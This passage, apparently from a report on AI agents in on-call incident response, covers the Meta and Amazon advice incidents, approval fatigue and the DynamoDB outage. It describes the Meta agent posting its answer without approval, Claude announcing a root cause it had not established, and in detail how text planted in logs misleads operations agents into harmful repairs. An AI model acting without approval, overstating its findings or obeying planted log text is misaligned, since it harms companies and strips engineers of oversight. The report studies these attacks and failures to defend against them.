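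The value of h depends heavily on which actions the agent may take. Palcuie advises rolling back a suspected release, if rollbacks are easy, and then checking whether the errors stop. If they don't, the team has lost a few minutes and ruled out one explanation. A wrong diagnosis that leads to a deletion does far more harm.

The formula gives an average but doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If all 30 wrong diagnoses are cache losses that the agent mistakes for rising demand, and it gets everything else right, its accuracy is still 85%. But it now makes the same mistake in the same kind of incident 30 times a month, so either nearly all of its wrong actions do harm or nearly none do. If the chance of harm is again one in ten, nine companies out of ten have no worsened incidents and the tenth has 30 every month until someone notices, though the average across all ten is still three.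 If the 30 errors were independent, a company would see ten or more worsened incidents in fewer than one month in a thousand.

Failures of the same kind also tend to happen together. A faulty update to the cache software could break the cache in every region on the same night, and the agent would misdiagnose all of those incidents within an hour, when the engineers have the least time to check its work.

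Repeated errors also defeat the obvious safeguard of asking more than once. If an agent is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote among five investigations is right about 97% of the time:

10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.973

But Claude gave Palcuie the same wrong answer about the cache every time. If five investigations all reached that answer, an engineer might take their agreement as confirmation. A vote among different models could help, provided they don't all tend to produce the same wrong explanation.

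Repeated errors are easier to correct than random ones once someone recognises the pattern, because a single note can correct all 30, as Palcuie's did for the cache. But the pattern is hard to notice in an overall accuracy figure. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, warn of a similar problem in benchmarks, where engineers read the best average score as a recommendation for their own system.

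Resolve AI's trial period partly addresses this, because its agent takes over only the alert rules on which it has a good record. But an alert rule groups incidents by symptom. A rule for high error rates might fire 100 times during a trial, 90 times because of real demand and 10 times because of a lost cache. An agent that always answers "add servers" would be right 90% of the time without ever diagnosing a cache loss correctly. The team would discover this only if it sorted the results by the cause its engineers eventually confirmed. For failures too rare to occur during a trial, the team can break a test copy of the system on purpose and compare the agent's diagnosis with the fault the engineers introduced.

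## Meta and Amazon's store: people who follow an agent's advice

Palcuie recognised Claude's mistake about the cache because he had seen the same outage many times. In two incidents that became public in March 2026, one at Meta and one at Amazon's online store, an employee caused damage by following wrong advice from an AI tool. Neither tool was on call, and by the companies' accounts neither one changed a production system itself. The same risk applies to L1 agents, which only advise, and to L2 agents, because an engineer who presses Approve is also relying on the agent's advice.

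### Meta: an answer on an internal forum

The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent resembled OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Meta's agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

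Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to view, according to Futurism. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

Meta confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled". This can be true even though the data was exposed, if nobody misused it. A source quoted in Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access, though Engadget suspects that this was luck.

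The Information calls the agent "rogue", while Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes. The one action it took without approval was posting its answer, so its user had no chance to check the answer first, though they might not have noticed the mistake. A wrong answer becomes dangerous as soon as someone with enough permissions follows it, even though posting a message looks harmless. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can also post messages without approval.

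A person made the harmful change, so tighter limits on the agent's access to production wouldn't have helped, but a check on the change itself might have. Before anyone widens access to data, software can list who would gain access and to what. Most engineers who expected to add twelve colleagues would stop if they saw thousands of people on the list. Meta hasn't said whether it had such a check. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentions other issues that contributed to the exposure, but they aren't described in the public accounts.

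### Amazon's store: advice from an outdated page

Roytburg (2026) reported on March 12, in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the longest, customers couldn't complete purchases or see their account details or product prices for nearly six hours.

On March 10, Amazon discussed the outages at a weekly operations meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. It also named as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were not fully established. According to Roytburg, the newspaper later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

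Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. It says the recent outages were unrelated, none involved AI-written code, and only one involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that "an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Roytburg quotes Amazon as blaming "an agent", so the company seems to have reworded its statement, but in both versions the engineer acted on the advice.

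Amazon hasn't said which outage involved the old wiki, though Roytburg's headline links the wiki to the crashes. The company blamed the six-hour outage on a faulty code deployment, according to the Financial Times. That outage could be the one involving the wiki, if the engineer deployed the faulty code on the tool's advice, but nobody has confirmed this.

In the same statement, Amazon says that the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. It made a similar argument about the Kiro outage. Amazon is right that one engineer's mistake shouldn't affect so much, whatever led to it. But by its own account, the engineer was following an AI tool's advice, so the tool contributed to the mistake.

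Amazon hasn't published the advice, but an invented example shows how an old page can mislead an engineer. According to a wiki page from 2023, a shop's price service has a spare server, so engineers can restart the main one at any time. The team removed the spare in 2025, but nobody updated the page. When the service gets stuck, an engineer asks an agent how to fix it. The agent finds the page and answers, "Restart the main server. The spare will take over." An engineer who opened the page might notice its age, but the agent's answer leaves out the date and implies that the spare still exists.

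Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the real page may not have contained the advice, and that the tool worked it out from other text there. A link to the page with the date of its last edit would give the engineer a reason to doubt the answer. Better still, the agent could list the price servers that are running now, which would show that there is no spare.

Amazon and the press also disagree about what changed afterwards. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It also says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims, but Amazon doesn't specify which. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must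 document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If that rule covers all changes, not just AI-assisted ones, it doesn't contradict Amazon's denial. Amazon most likely did add human review, though perhaps not specifically for AI.

### How often people approve, and how much they catch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's permission prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users were then approving 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

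Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic showed testers commands that were known to be dangerous, according to the blog Hyrax. The testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that checks each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well early and late.

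Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. That change also makes its product more convenient, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable. Hyrax doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, which is a lot for a production system. Anthropic left the new mode optional for its Enterprise plan and for customers who use Claude through cloud providers.

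The test may not predict what an on-call engineer would catch. An engineer approving a rollback for a live shop sees fewer proposals than a programmer does and has more to lose from a bad one, which should make them more careful. But they may also have just woken up and be less alert.

Psychologists studied the same problem long before language models and call it automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, and it was usually right. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong recommendations even though reliable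 instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

### Why a careful engineer still approves

An engineer who has to approve an agent's proposal during an outage has very little time to check it. Every minute of checking is another minute in which customers can't pay, and if the proposal is right, the check only delayed the repair. Engineers on short-staffed teams have even less time, because each of them has more incidents to handle. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, although Amazon disputes that the cuts caused an increase in outages.

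The approver may also see only the evidence the agent presents, which will usually support its proposal. A new colleague who saw only the graph from Palcuie's cache incident would have had no reason to doubt Claude. The students in the flight simulator did have other instruments, so independent evidence isn't enough if the approver isn't in the habit of checking it.

Harmless requests get engineers into the habit of approving without reading. An engineer who has approved 49 sensible restarts has learned that approving is safe and that reading each request takes time without changing the outcome. Telling people to pay attention does little, because this is a reasonable lesson to draw from those 49 cases.

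Finally, language models explain wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A colleague who is guessing usually hesitates or leaves out details that an expert would include, but a model can name the right services, quote real log lines and still draw the wrong conclusion. Palcuie says he has to stop Claude from announcing that it has found the root cause when it has only found three possible ones. If an agent listed all three, with the evidence against each, the approver could check them.

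### A thousand proposals

Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 proposals in a quarter, and that 20 of them would do harm. Its reviewers catch half of those. The number of harmful actions carried out is

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 10

The catch rate depends on how many of the harmful proposals the reviewers read carefully and how many of those they recognise as harmful. In this example, they read 16 of the 20 carefully and recognise ten. The table shows how different conditions might change the result. All the numbers are invented.

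| Conditions | Harmful proposals read carefully | Recognised as harmful | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewers are tired and overloaded | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Reviewers see only the agent's explanation | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Reviewers also see a dry run and live measurements | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| The same, but 900 routine proposals run without review | 18 | 16 | 4 |

In the last row, two of the harmful proposals are among the 900 that nobody reviews, so the agent carries them out. The reviewers still do better overall because they have fewer proposals to read. At three minutes each, 1,000 proposals take 50 hours and 100 take five. Reviewing fewer proposals helps only if the team sorts them well. If ten of the harmful ones were among the 900, the agent would carry out at least ten, no matter how carefully the reviewers read the rest.

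If reviewers caught harmful proposals at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the agent would carry out about 17 of the 20. At the testers' rate after 50 prompts, it would carry out 19. At the classifier's rate, it would carry out about two. These rates come from coding commands, so they are only a rough guide to mitigations.

A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers read the same persuasive explanation, because they will tend to miss the same harmful proposals. If each catches half of the 20, the number that get through is closer to ten than to the five expected if they reviewed independently. The second reviewer adds more by starting from the telemetry and reading the agent's explanation last.

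The example also shows why a team can learn so little about its catch rate from its approval rate. If the reviewers reject the ten harmful proposals they recognise and 20 harmless ones, they approve 97%. They would also approve 97% if they rejected all 20 harmful proposals and ten harmless ones, or no harmful proposals and 30 harmless ones. To measure its catch rate, a team can occasionally plant a harmful proposal, such as a restart of the wrong database, and make sure that it won't run if someone approves it.

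People may review more carefully when an agent asks less often about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through the rest. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google expect the same problem in code review. They write that reading every line won't scale when AI produces four to ten times as much code, and leads to rubber-stamping, so they want people to review designs and policies instead. An engineer can then think a rule through once, without the pressure of an incident, but a mistake in the rule affects every action taken under it.

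### The dispute over operators' skill

A person can reject a bad proposal only if they know enough to recognise it. Engineers have traditionally learned to do that by handling incidents themselves, but agents are taking over the easier ones.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched the controls for months may be clumsy in an emergency, when they most need to be better than usual. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned running it by hand, but their successors never get the chance to learn them. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short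 time in each shift or, where that is impractical, having them practice on simulators.

Palcuie worries about the same thing. He asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, and the engineer approves it and it works. He says experienced responders are good because they have been through painful outages and watched others debug. Junior engineers who never handle the easy incidents may not know how to respond when the model can't solve a large one. He also sees a loss of motivation. A small on-call team fixes the causes of its alerts because it doesn't want to be woken by them again, and an agent that handles the alerts at night removes that incentive.

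Palcuie calls on-call duty a tax on people's sleep and relationships, and would like agents to take over routine repairs so that engineers can prevent whole classes of failure. He doesn't conclude that people should keep doing this work by hand, but he says he hasn't resolved the question.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call attempts to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills" counterproductive. They think engineers should instead design the limits on agents, decide what counts as a correct response, and oversee the agents' behaviour. They argue that a team that repaired everything by hand would fall further behind each year, because Google expects AI to quadruple the rate at which its developers change software.

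Google's own design still depends on expert operators, however. Its AI Operator passes an incident to a person if it can't find the cause or if the incident falls outside its safe limits. At L2, a person may get a proposal because it failed a safety check. People therefore get the hardest cases without the easy ones that used to prepare them. Human experts also have to verify the best test data for the agents, and someone who has never diagnosed an outage will find it hard to judge whether an agent diagnosed one correctly. AI Operator partly addresses this by handing over its whole investigation, so the engineer doesn't start from nothing. This saves time if the investigation is sound, but a flawed one could mislead an engineer who can't spot the errors.

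Separating two skills resolves part of the disagreement. Engineers don't need to practise typing a rollback command quickly if software can do it. But they do need the judgement to recognise that a lost cache can look like a rush of customers, and Google's approach relies on this as much as Palcuie's does. The remaining dispute is whether engineers can learn this judgement by designing limits and reading agents' investigations, or only by repairing systems themselves.

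There is some evidence from medicine that skills can fade quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes could explain part of the drop. Spotting growths on a screen is also quite different from diagnosing a software failure.

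Even if engineers do lose skill, practice on live incidents may cause more disruption than it prevents. Suppose a team has 110 incidents a year and its agent can handle 100 of them. If engineers repair those 100 by hand for practice and take five minutes longer on each, customers suffer 500 extra minutes of disruption. If the practice makes the engineers 30 minutes faster on each of the ten hard incidents, it prevents 300 minutes. On these invented numbers, the practice adds to total disruption if every incident affects the same number of customers. Hard incidents often affect many more, however. If each affects ten times as many customers as a routine one, the 300 minutes count as 3,000, which is more than the 500 added. Practice on a test copy of the system avoids the extra disruption, though it takes up the engineers' time.

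A controlled trial could settle much of this. A company would randomly assign some on-call engineers to diagnose and repair a share of routine incidents themselves, while others only review the agent's work. A third group could review the agent's work and also practise on simulated failures. After a year, all three groups would face the same staged incidents, some with the agent switched off and some with the agent giving confident but wrong advice. The company would compare how long the engineers took, how often they found the true cause, how many harmful proposals they approved and how much damage their own actions did. It would need to report newcomers' results separately, because experienced engineers might do well for years on what they already know. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Google has enough incidents to run controlled comparisons of SRE practices, so it is one of the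 few companies that could run this trial.

If the engineers who only review did as well as the others, Google's position would look right, at least for the kinds of failure in the trial. If they did worse, but engineers who practiced on simulated incidents did as well as those who had repaired live ones, companies could automate routine repairs and run regular exercises. If only engineers who had repaired live incidents did well, companies would have to keep some of that work for people, even where an agent could do it faster.

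## Logs and alerts as untrusted input

The outdated wiki page at Amazon misled an engineer by accident, but an outsider can mislead an agent deliberately by getting text into the logs it reads. When a customer of an online shop mistypes a username or requests a page that doesn't exist, the shop's software often records what the customer typed. An agent that later investigates the error reads that text along with the software's own messages.

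Security researchers have manipulated telemetry in test systems to steer operations agents towards harmful repairs, and have found the same weakness in products already in use. Their studies and advisories, and the press coverage of them, describe no real outage caused this way. Such an outage could be hard to recognise, though, because in the records it would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

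### Who can write to the evidence

Suppose a shop's log contains this line:

```
14:02 WARNING search failed: no product named "blue teapot"
```

A programmer wrote most of the log line, the computer added the time, and a customer supplied "blue teapot". An ordinary monitoring program counts the warnings and ignores the product name. A language model processes the whole line as text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating the customer's words as information about the system. If those words looked like an explanation of the failure, the model might use them in its diagnosis. Prompt injection means planting text in a model's input to change its behavior.

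Outsiders control a good deal of what a system logs. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied AI assistants for security teams and named web addresses, lookups of internet names and the description a browser gives of itself among the fields that attackers can fill in. But some evidence is much harder for an outsider to alter:

| Evidence | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
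| Text inside error logs | Anyone who can send the shop a request |
| Error rates, and alerts based on them | Anyone who can send enough failing requests |
| Support tickets and public posts | Anyone |
| The record of releases | Engineers and the deployment system |
| The settings now in force | Engineers and programs with write access |

In the checkout incident at the start of this report, the agent's best evidence was the record of the 01:58 release, which no customer could have written.

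Incident management systems are starting to use public posts as evidence too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that looks for signs of outages in support tickets, forums and social media. They argue that the effort of writing a report filters out noise. That is probably true of idle complaints, but someone who wanted to fake an outage would make the effort. Detectr sends its reports to teams for triage, so a false one would mostly waste their time. A false report would matter more if an agent could act on it by itself.

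### From a request to a change in production

The agent may have credentials for the shop's production system that an outsider lacks. The table traces misleading text from the outsider to a production change and shows what could stop it at each step.

| Step | Possible boundary |
|---|---|
| An outsider sends a request containing the text | None, since a public website has to accept requests |
| The shop's software logs the failed request | Record less of what the outsider sent |
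| The agent reads the log | Replace outside text with neutral labels |
| The agent proposes a repair | Require evidence that outsiders can't write |
| A tool changes production | Check the action against fixed limits |

The last boundary matters most because, once the agent has read the outsider's text, that text may influence its diagnosis, its proposal and its explanation to the engineer. As at PocketOS, the tool that makes the change therefore needs its own checks to block harmful requests.

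### Experiments with misleading telemetry

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an outsider could exploit this. They used three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking system. The simulated attacker had no inside knowledge and could use only the public side of each application, as a customer would.

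The attacker planted false explanations of errors. Each explanation pointed to a repair that would weaken the system: installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a program version with known security flaws, or loosening a security setting. The researchers tried every combination of application, repair, two designs of agent and two OpenAI models, five times each:

3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 180 trials

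The agent chose the harmful repair in about 90% of trials: 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Attacks on the hotel system succeeded least often, at 82%, because outsiders could influence only the web addresses in its records, and the format of those addresses garbled the planted text.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested standard prompt injections, which try to replace the agent's task with another one, in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker. None worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in more than half the attempts. False explanations are harder to spot because they supply what the agent is already looking for, a cause and a repair. Detection tools from Microsoft and Meta also consistently missed them.

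The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In one example, the attacker didn't know the exact version of the web server, but the agent looked it up and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer who checked that detail before pressing Approve would have found it correct.

The 90% figure counts repairs that the agent only recommended, which a person could still have rejected. The applications had no real fault, so there was no true cause for the agent to find instead of the planted one. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, though the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. Both tested models were old by late 2026.

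### Newer models and real products

A later test, *LogJack*, suggests that some newer models resist planted commands well. It put 32 attack texts into cloud logs and tested eight models five times on each. Under one of three sets of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command word for word, while the weakest model did so in 86.2% of attempts.

Zero failures in 160 attempts is a good result, but it doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a model that failed 1.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all of them:

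(1 − 0.019)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

An outsider can try far more than 160 times. The result also concerns commands the model copied exactly, so it provides little evidence about false explanations, which worked much better in the earlier experiments.

Researchers have found the same weakness in products. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, from the security company Tenable, describes how text in a customer's logs could lead Google's cloud assistant to show the customer a link to a fraudulent page when asked to analyse those logs. Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity, and SecurityWeek reported that Google had patched it. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Meta's in-house agent resembled, stored outside text in logs that it might later read. In Eye Security's test, the agent noticed the planted text and raised a warning. OpenClaw's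 maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

SC Media reports that in a demonstration called GhostJacking, the security company Tenet gave a Cursor agent permission to read a website's security logs and change the site's settings. After reading planted log entries, the agent changed the records that direct the site's web and email traffic. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, nobody has confirmed such an attack on a production system or verified any damage to a customer.

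Manipulated telemetry can also do harm even when the agent makes no changes. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a conference poster from Salesforce, lists suppressed detections and decoy investigations among the effects on security agents. In incident management, planted text could lead an agent such as Anthropic's to conclude that a serious alert can wait until morning.

### What each defence assumes

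Pasquini and colleagues propose cleaning the telemetry before the agent reads it. Their software, AIOpsShield, first sends a harmless marker through an application's public inputs and records where it appears in the telemetry. It then replaces outside text in those places with labels. A username might become "User#12", and the same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original logs. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, and they report almost no loss in the agent's normal performance.

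This defence assumes the team has found every place where outside text enters. The researchers acknowledge that AIOpsShield could miss an input or fail on logs without a regular structure, and that it doesn't cover other channels, such as a malicious tool. A new release can also add a log line that nobody has checked. Rerunning the same attacks gives weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works and looks for a gap.

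Cleaning can also remove text that the agent needs. This is usually not a concern, but in Anthropic's New Year's Eve incident, Claude could not have spotted the shared email template if each address had been replaced with an unrelated label.

A second approach is to separate the part of the system that reads logs from the part that acts. PointGuard AI recommends this wherever it is practical, and Yang and colleagues built their system, AOI, around it. One agent runs read-only commands, another summarises the output, a third plans, and a fourth makes changes. The planner never reads the raw logs. But a faithful summary may well repeat a false explanation that looked plausible in the log, and if it does, the separation doesn't protect production. Yang and colleagues report gains in solving test incidents, not in resisting planted text.

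The separation is stronger if the reading agent can't pass on any free text. Suppose it can only fill in a form with one of 12 services and one of four actions, such as restarting or adding a server. It can then make only 48 requests, and a team can examine all of them in advance. Planted text might still get the wrong service restarted, but it couldn't get untrusted software installed, because the form has no option for that. The drawback is that the agent can't propose a repair that isn't on the form.

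Fixed limits on actions work even when an attacker has tampered with the logs and the model fails to detect it. However, a team must be able to define harmful actions beforehand, which is easier for some actions than for others. Few emergency repairs need software from a new source, so a company can forbid that outright. Rolling back to an earlier version is harder to restrict because it is also one of the most useful mitigations. A malicious rollback resembles a legitimate one, which is probably why it was the attacker's most successful repair, at 93%. Allowing every rollback would permit this attack, so a better rule would allow rollbacks only to versions that the company has recently run and that have no known security flaws.

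Bilal and colleagues propose defining each autonomy level by the tools an agent may read with, those it may write with, and the gates it can't bypass. Under this scheme, closing an alert should count as a write action. The paging software could block an agent from closing an alert while customers' error rate is still high, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

Of the three, limits on actions should come first, since they still work when planted text gets past the others. Google's action gateway, which a later section covers, enforces such limits. Cleaning also helps because limits can't stop every harmful action that looks like a normal repair.

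### The agent's own conversation

Agents can also leak sensitive information. On April 2, 2026, Microsoft confirmed in *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) that its on-call agent had a critical flaw in how it checked who was connecting. The official record Microsoft filed, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates its severity 8.6 out of 10 and describes an unauthorised attacker obtaining information over a network. The attacker needed no existing privileges.

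In Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026), Yanir Tsarimi of Enclave AI, who found the flaw, describes how outsiders could watch the agent's activity as it ran, including its exchanges with users. Microsoft's advisory doesn't list what was exposed. Microsoft rated the effect on confidentiality as high but found no effect on the integrity or availability of systems, so the flaw exposed information without letting outsiders change production. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, with no action needed from customers, and stated that nobody had exploited it.

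In the checkout example, the incident conversation would include the names of internal services, the number of database connections, the faulty release and log lines that might contain customers' email addresses. If the agent opened a settings file, the conversation might also include a password. An outsider who could read all this during an outage would know what was broken and what the engineers planned to do next.

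Read-only permissions and approval prompts wouldn't have prevented this, because they limit what the agent does, not who can read its conversation. A company can reduce the damage by keeping passwords out of the files and logs the agent reads, and by storing less of what the agent finds. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that audit records of telemetry contain identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints of the data), with pointers to the full content. It recommends this because of the cost of storing everything, but such records would also expose less if they leaked. They wouldn't protect a live conversation like the one outsiders could observe here.

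A separate flaw in Azure SRE Agent followed in August. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity at 9.9 and describes a missing permission check that let someone with authorised access gain more privileges. Someone who can gain control of an agent's service directly may not need to mislead the agent, in which case clean logs would offer no protection. A narrow role for the agent could still limit the damage, provided the intruder couldn't widen it.

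## The 2025 DynamoDB outage: automation that works against its operators

Ordinary automation, meaning programs that follow fixed rules, caused the outage that hit Amazon's cloud on October 19 and 20, 2025. No AI agent was involved, so the case isn't evidence of how well a language model judges an incident. But an on-call agent is also a program with permission to change production, and it can conflict with other programs and with engineers in the same ways.

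The failure began in Amazon's Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes it in detail. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later gave more details in a conference talk, and Kazuya published an automatically generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

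### How the address record became empty

Programs connect to DynamoDB by name. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the numeric address of a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region and their capacity changes constantly, so software keeps the DNS records up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and each one's share of the traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans from separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one copy fails.

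The three Enactors do the same work, but only the one holding a lock may change the records, while the others wait and try again. That night, one Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. By the time it got the lock, its plan was no longer newer than the one in use.

The plan numbers in this table are invented.

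| Step | What happens | Plan in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 110 is newer than the current plan, then waits for the lock | 109 |
| 2 | Enactor B applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Enactor A gets the lock and applies plan 110 without checking again | 110 |
| 4 | Enactor B's cleanup deletes plans much older than 145, including 110 | None |
| 5 | An Enactor tries to apply plan 146, and the update fails | None |

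A correct new plan would have ended the outage quickly, but step 5 made that impossible. With every update, the Enactor also had to save the plan then in use so that operators could return to it, and if the save failed, so did the update. Since the plan in use no longer existed, every update failed. DNS itself kept working normally and returned an answer with no addresses instead of an error.

Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that every mechanism involved was meant to make the system more reliable: the extra Enactors, the lock, the cleanup, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved plan. After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct and that later changes had introduced the fault, so a better review of the original design wouldn't have helped.

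### Fourteen hours of further failures

Engineers traced the failure to DNS in 50 minutes. One small team faced hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The plans had long random identifiers, which are hard to compare at night. The team's recovery tools also relied on the Enactor, the component that had failed, so engineers repaired some of those tools before restoring the address records at 2:25 AM.

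By then the outage had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. An EC2 program manages the physical machines and depends on DynamoDB to renew a lease with each of them every few minutes. During the outage the leases slowly expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them. It then queued them again, which added to the work. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. After trying several remedies, engineers began at 4:14 AM to limit incoming work and restart some of the program's hosts, which emptied the queues.

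New servers could then start, but their network settings arrived late. Software that checks the health of load balancers tested the servers before the settings were in place. Some checks failed on healthy equipment, then succeeded a little later, so the software kept removing equipment from service and putting it back. The extra load slowed the checks, and this triggered an automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a group of data centres that seems to be failing. The failover took working capacity away from customers who needed it. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped.

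| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Oct 19, 11:48 PM | The address record becomes empty |
| Oct 20, 12:38 AM | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the records; EC2's lease renewals start to pile up |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarts |
| 5:28 AM | New servers start again, but their network settings lag |
| 5:30 AM | Connection errors begin at some load balancers |
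| 5:38 AM | AWS finishes switching off the DNS automation in all regions |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects the failing health checks |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off the automatic failover |
| 1:50 PM | New servers start normally |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch the failover back on |
| 2:20 PM | The main disruption ends |
| Oct 28 | The corrected DNS automation is running in all regions |

The outage also made it harder for AWS's customers to respond. Some couldn't sign in to the AWS website until 1:25 AM. Customers couldn't open support cases until 2:40 AM, although the support site had moved to another region as planned. The site could bypass the account system if it stopped responding, but the system was returning wrong answers instead, which locked out legitimate users. A company that had to sign in through the same page to turn off its agent could have been unable to do so.

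### Mistakes that carry over to agents

AWS's lock made the Enactors take turns, but nothing determined which plan should take effect, so the plan written last did, even though it was the oldest. A team that adds an agent to a production system can easily create the same conflict. Suppose the shop's agent rolls back the 01:58 release, but a deployment program is set to keep the newest approved release running. A few minutes later the program reinstalls the bad release, though both have followed their rules. The team has to decide beforehand which takes priority, for example by making every rollback pause deployments to checkout.

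An agent can also act on stale information, and an approval gate makes this more likely because it adds a delay between reading and acting. Suppose the agent sees at 02:14 that release 58 is running and proposes rolling back to 57. At 02:17 an engineer installs release 59, which fixes the fault. At 02:19 the on-call engineer approves the proposal, and the rollback removes the fix.

The command should therefore be "replace 58 with 57", and the deployment tool should refuse it if 58 is no longer running. The tool has to make this comparison in the same step as the change, because a separate check can be out of date by the time the change is made, as happened at AWS. AWS did use this technique for its lock, where an update failed if the lock record had changed since the Enactor last read it. But the Enactor checked the plan's age only once, at the start.

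The third mistake concerns stopping and replacing the automation. AWS could stop its DNS automation, and did so in every region because the same fault could have occurred in any of them. The existing address records stayed in place, and DynamoDB could run for a while without adding capacity. But in Northern Virginia the automation was already stuck, so engineers needed another way to do its job. According to Howard, they had practised for updates that couldn't proceed, but with tools that depended on a working Enactor. Engineers could also turn off the failover, but they did so almost three hours after the first alert about the health checks.

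The equivalent for an agent would be a recovery procedure that engineers can reach only through the agent, or a credential that only the agent holds. In its guidance on agent systems, AWS warns against storing emergency procedures in systems that depend on the failing agent, relying on manual procedures that only one or two people understand, and writing such procedures once but never testing them. A simple test is to switch the agent off for a day, unannounced, and see whether the engineers can still handle the alerts it normally handles.

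AWS also planned to limit how much capacity the failover can remove from a single load balancer. The next section describes similar limits for an AI agent at Google.

### Tane's case for agents as first responders

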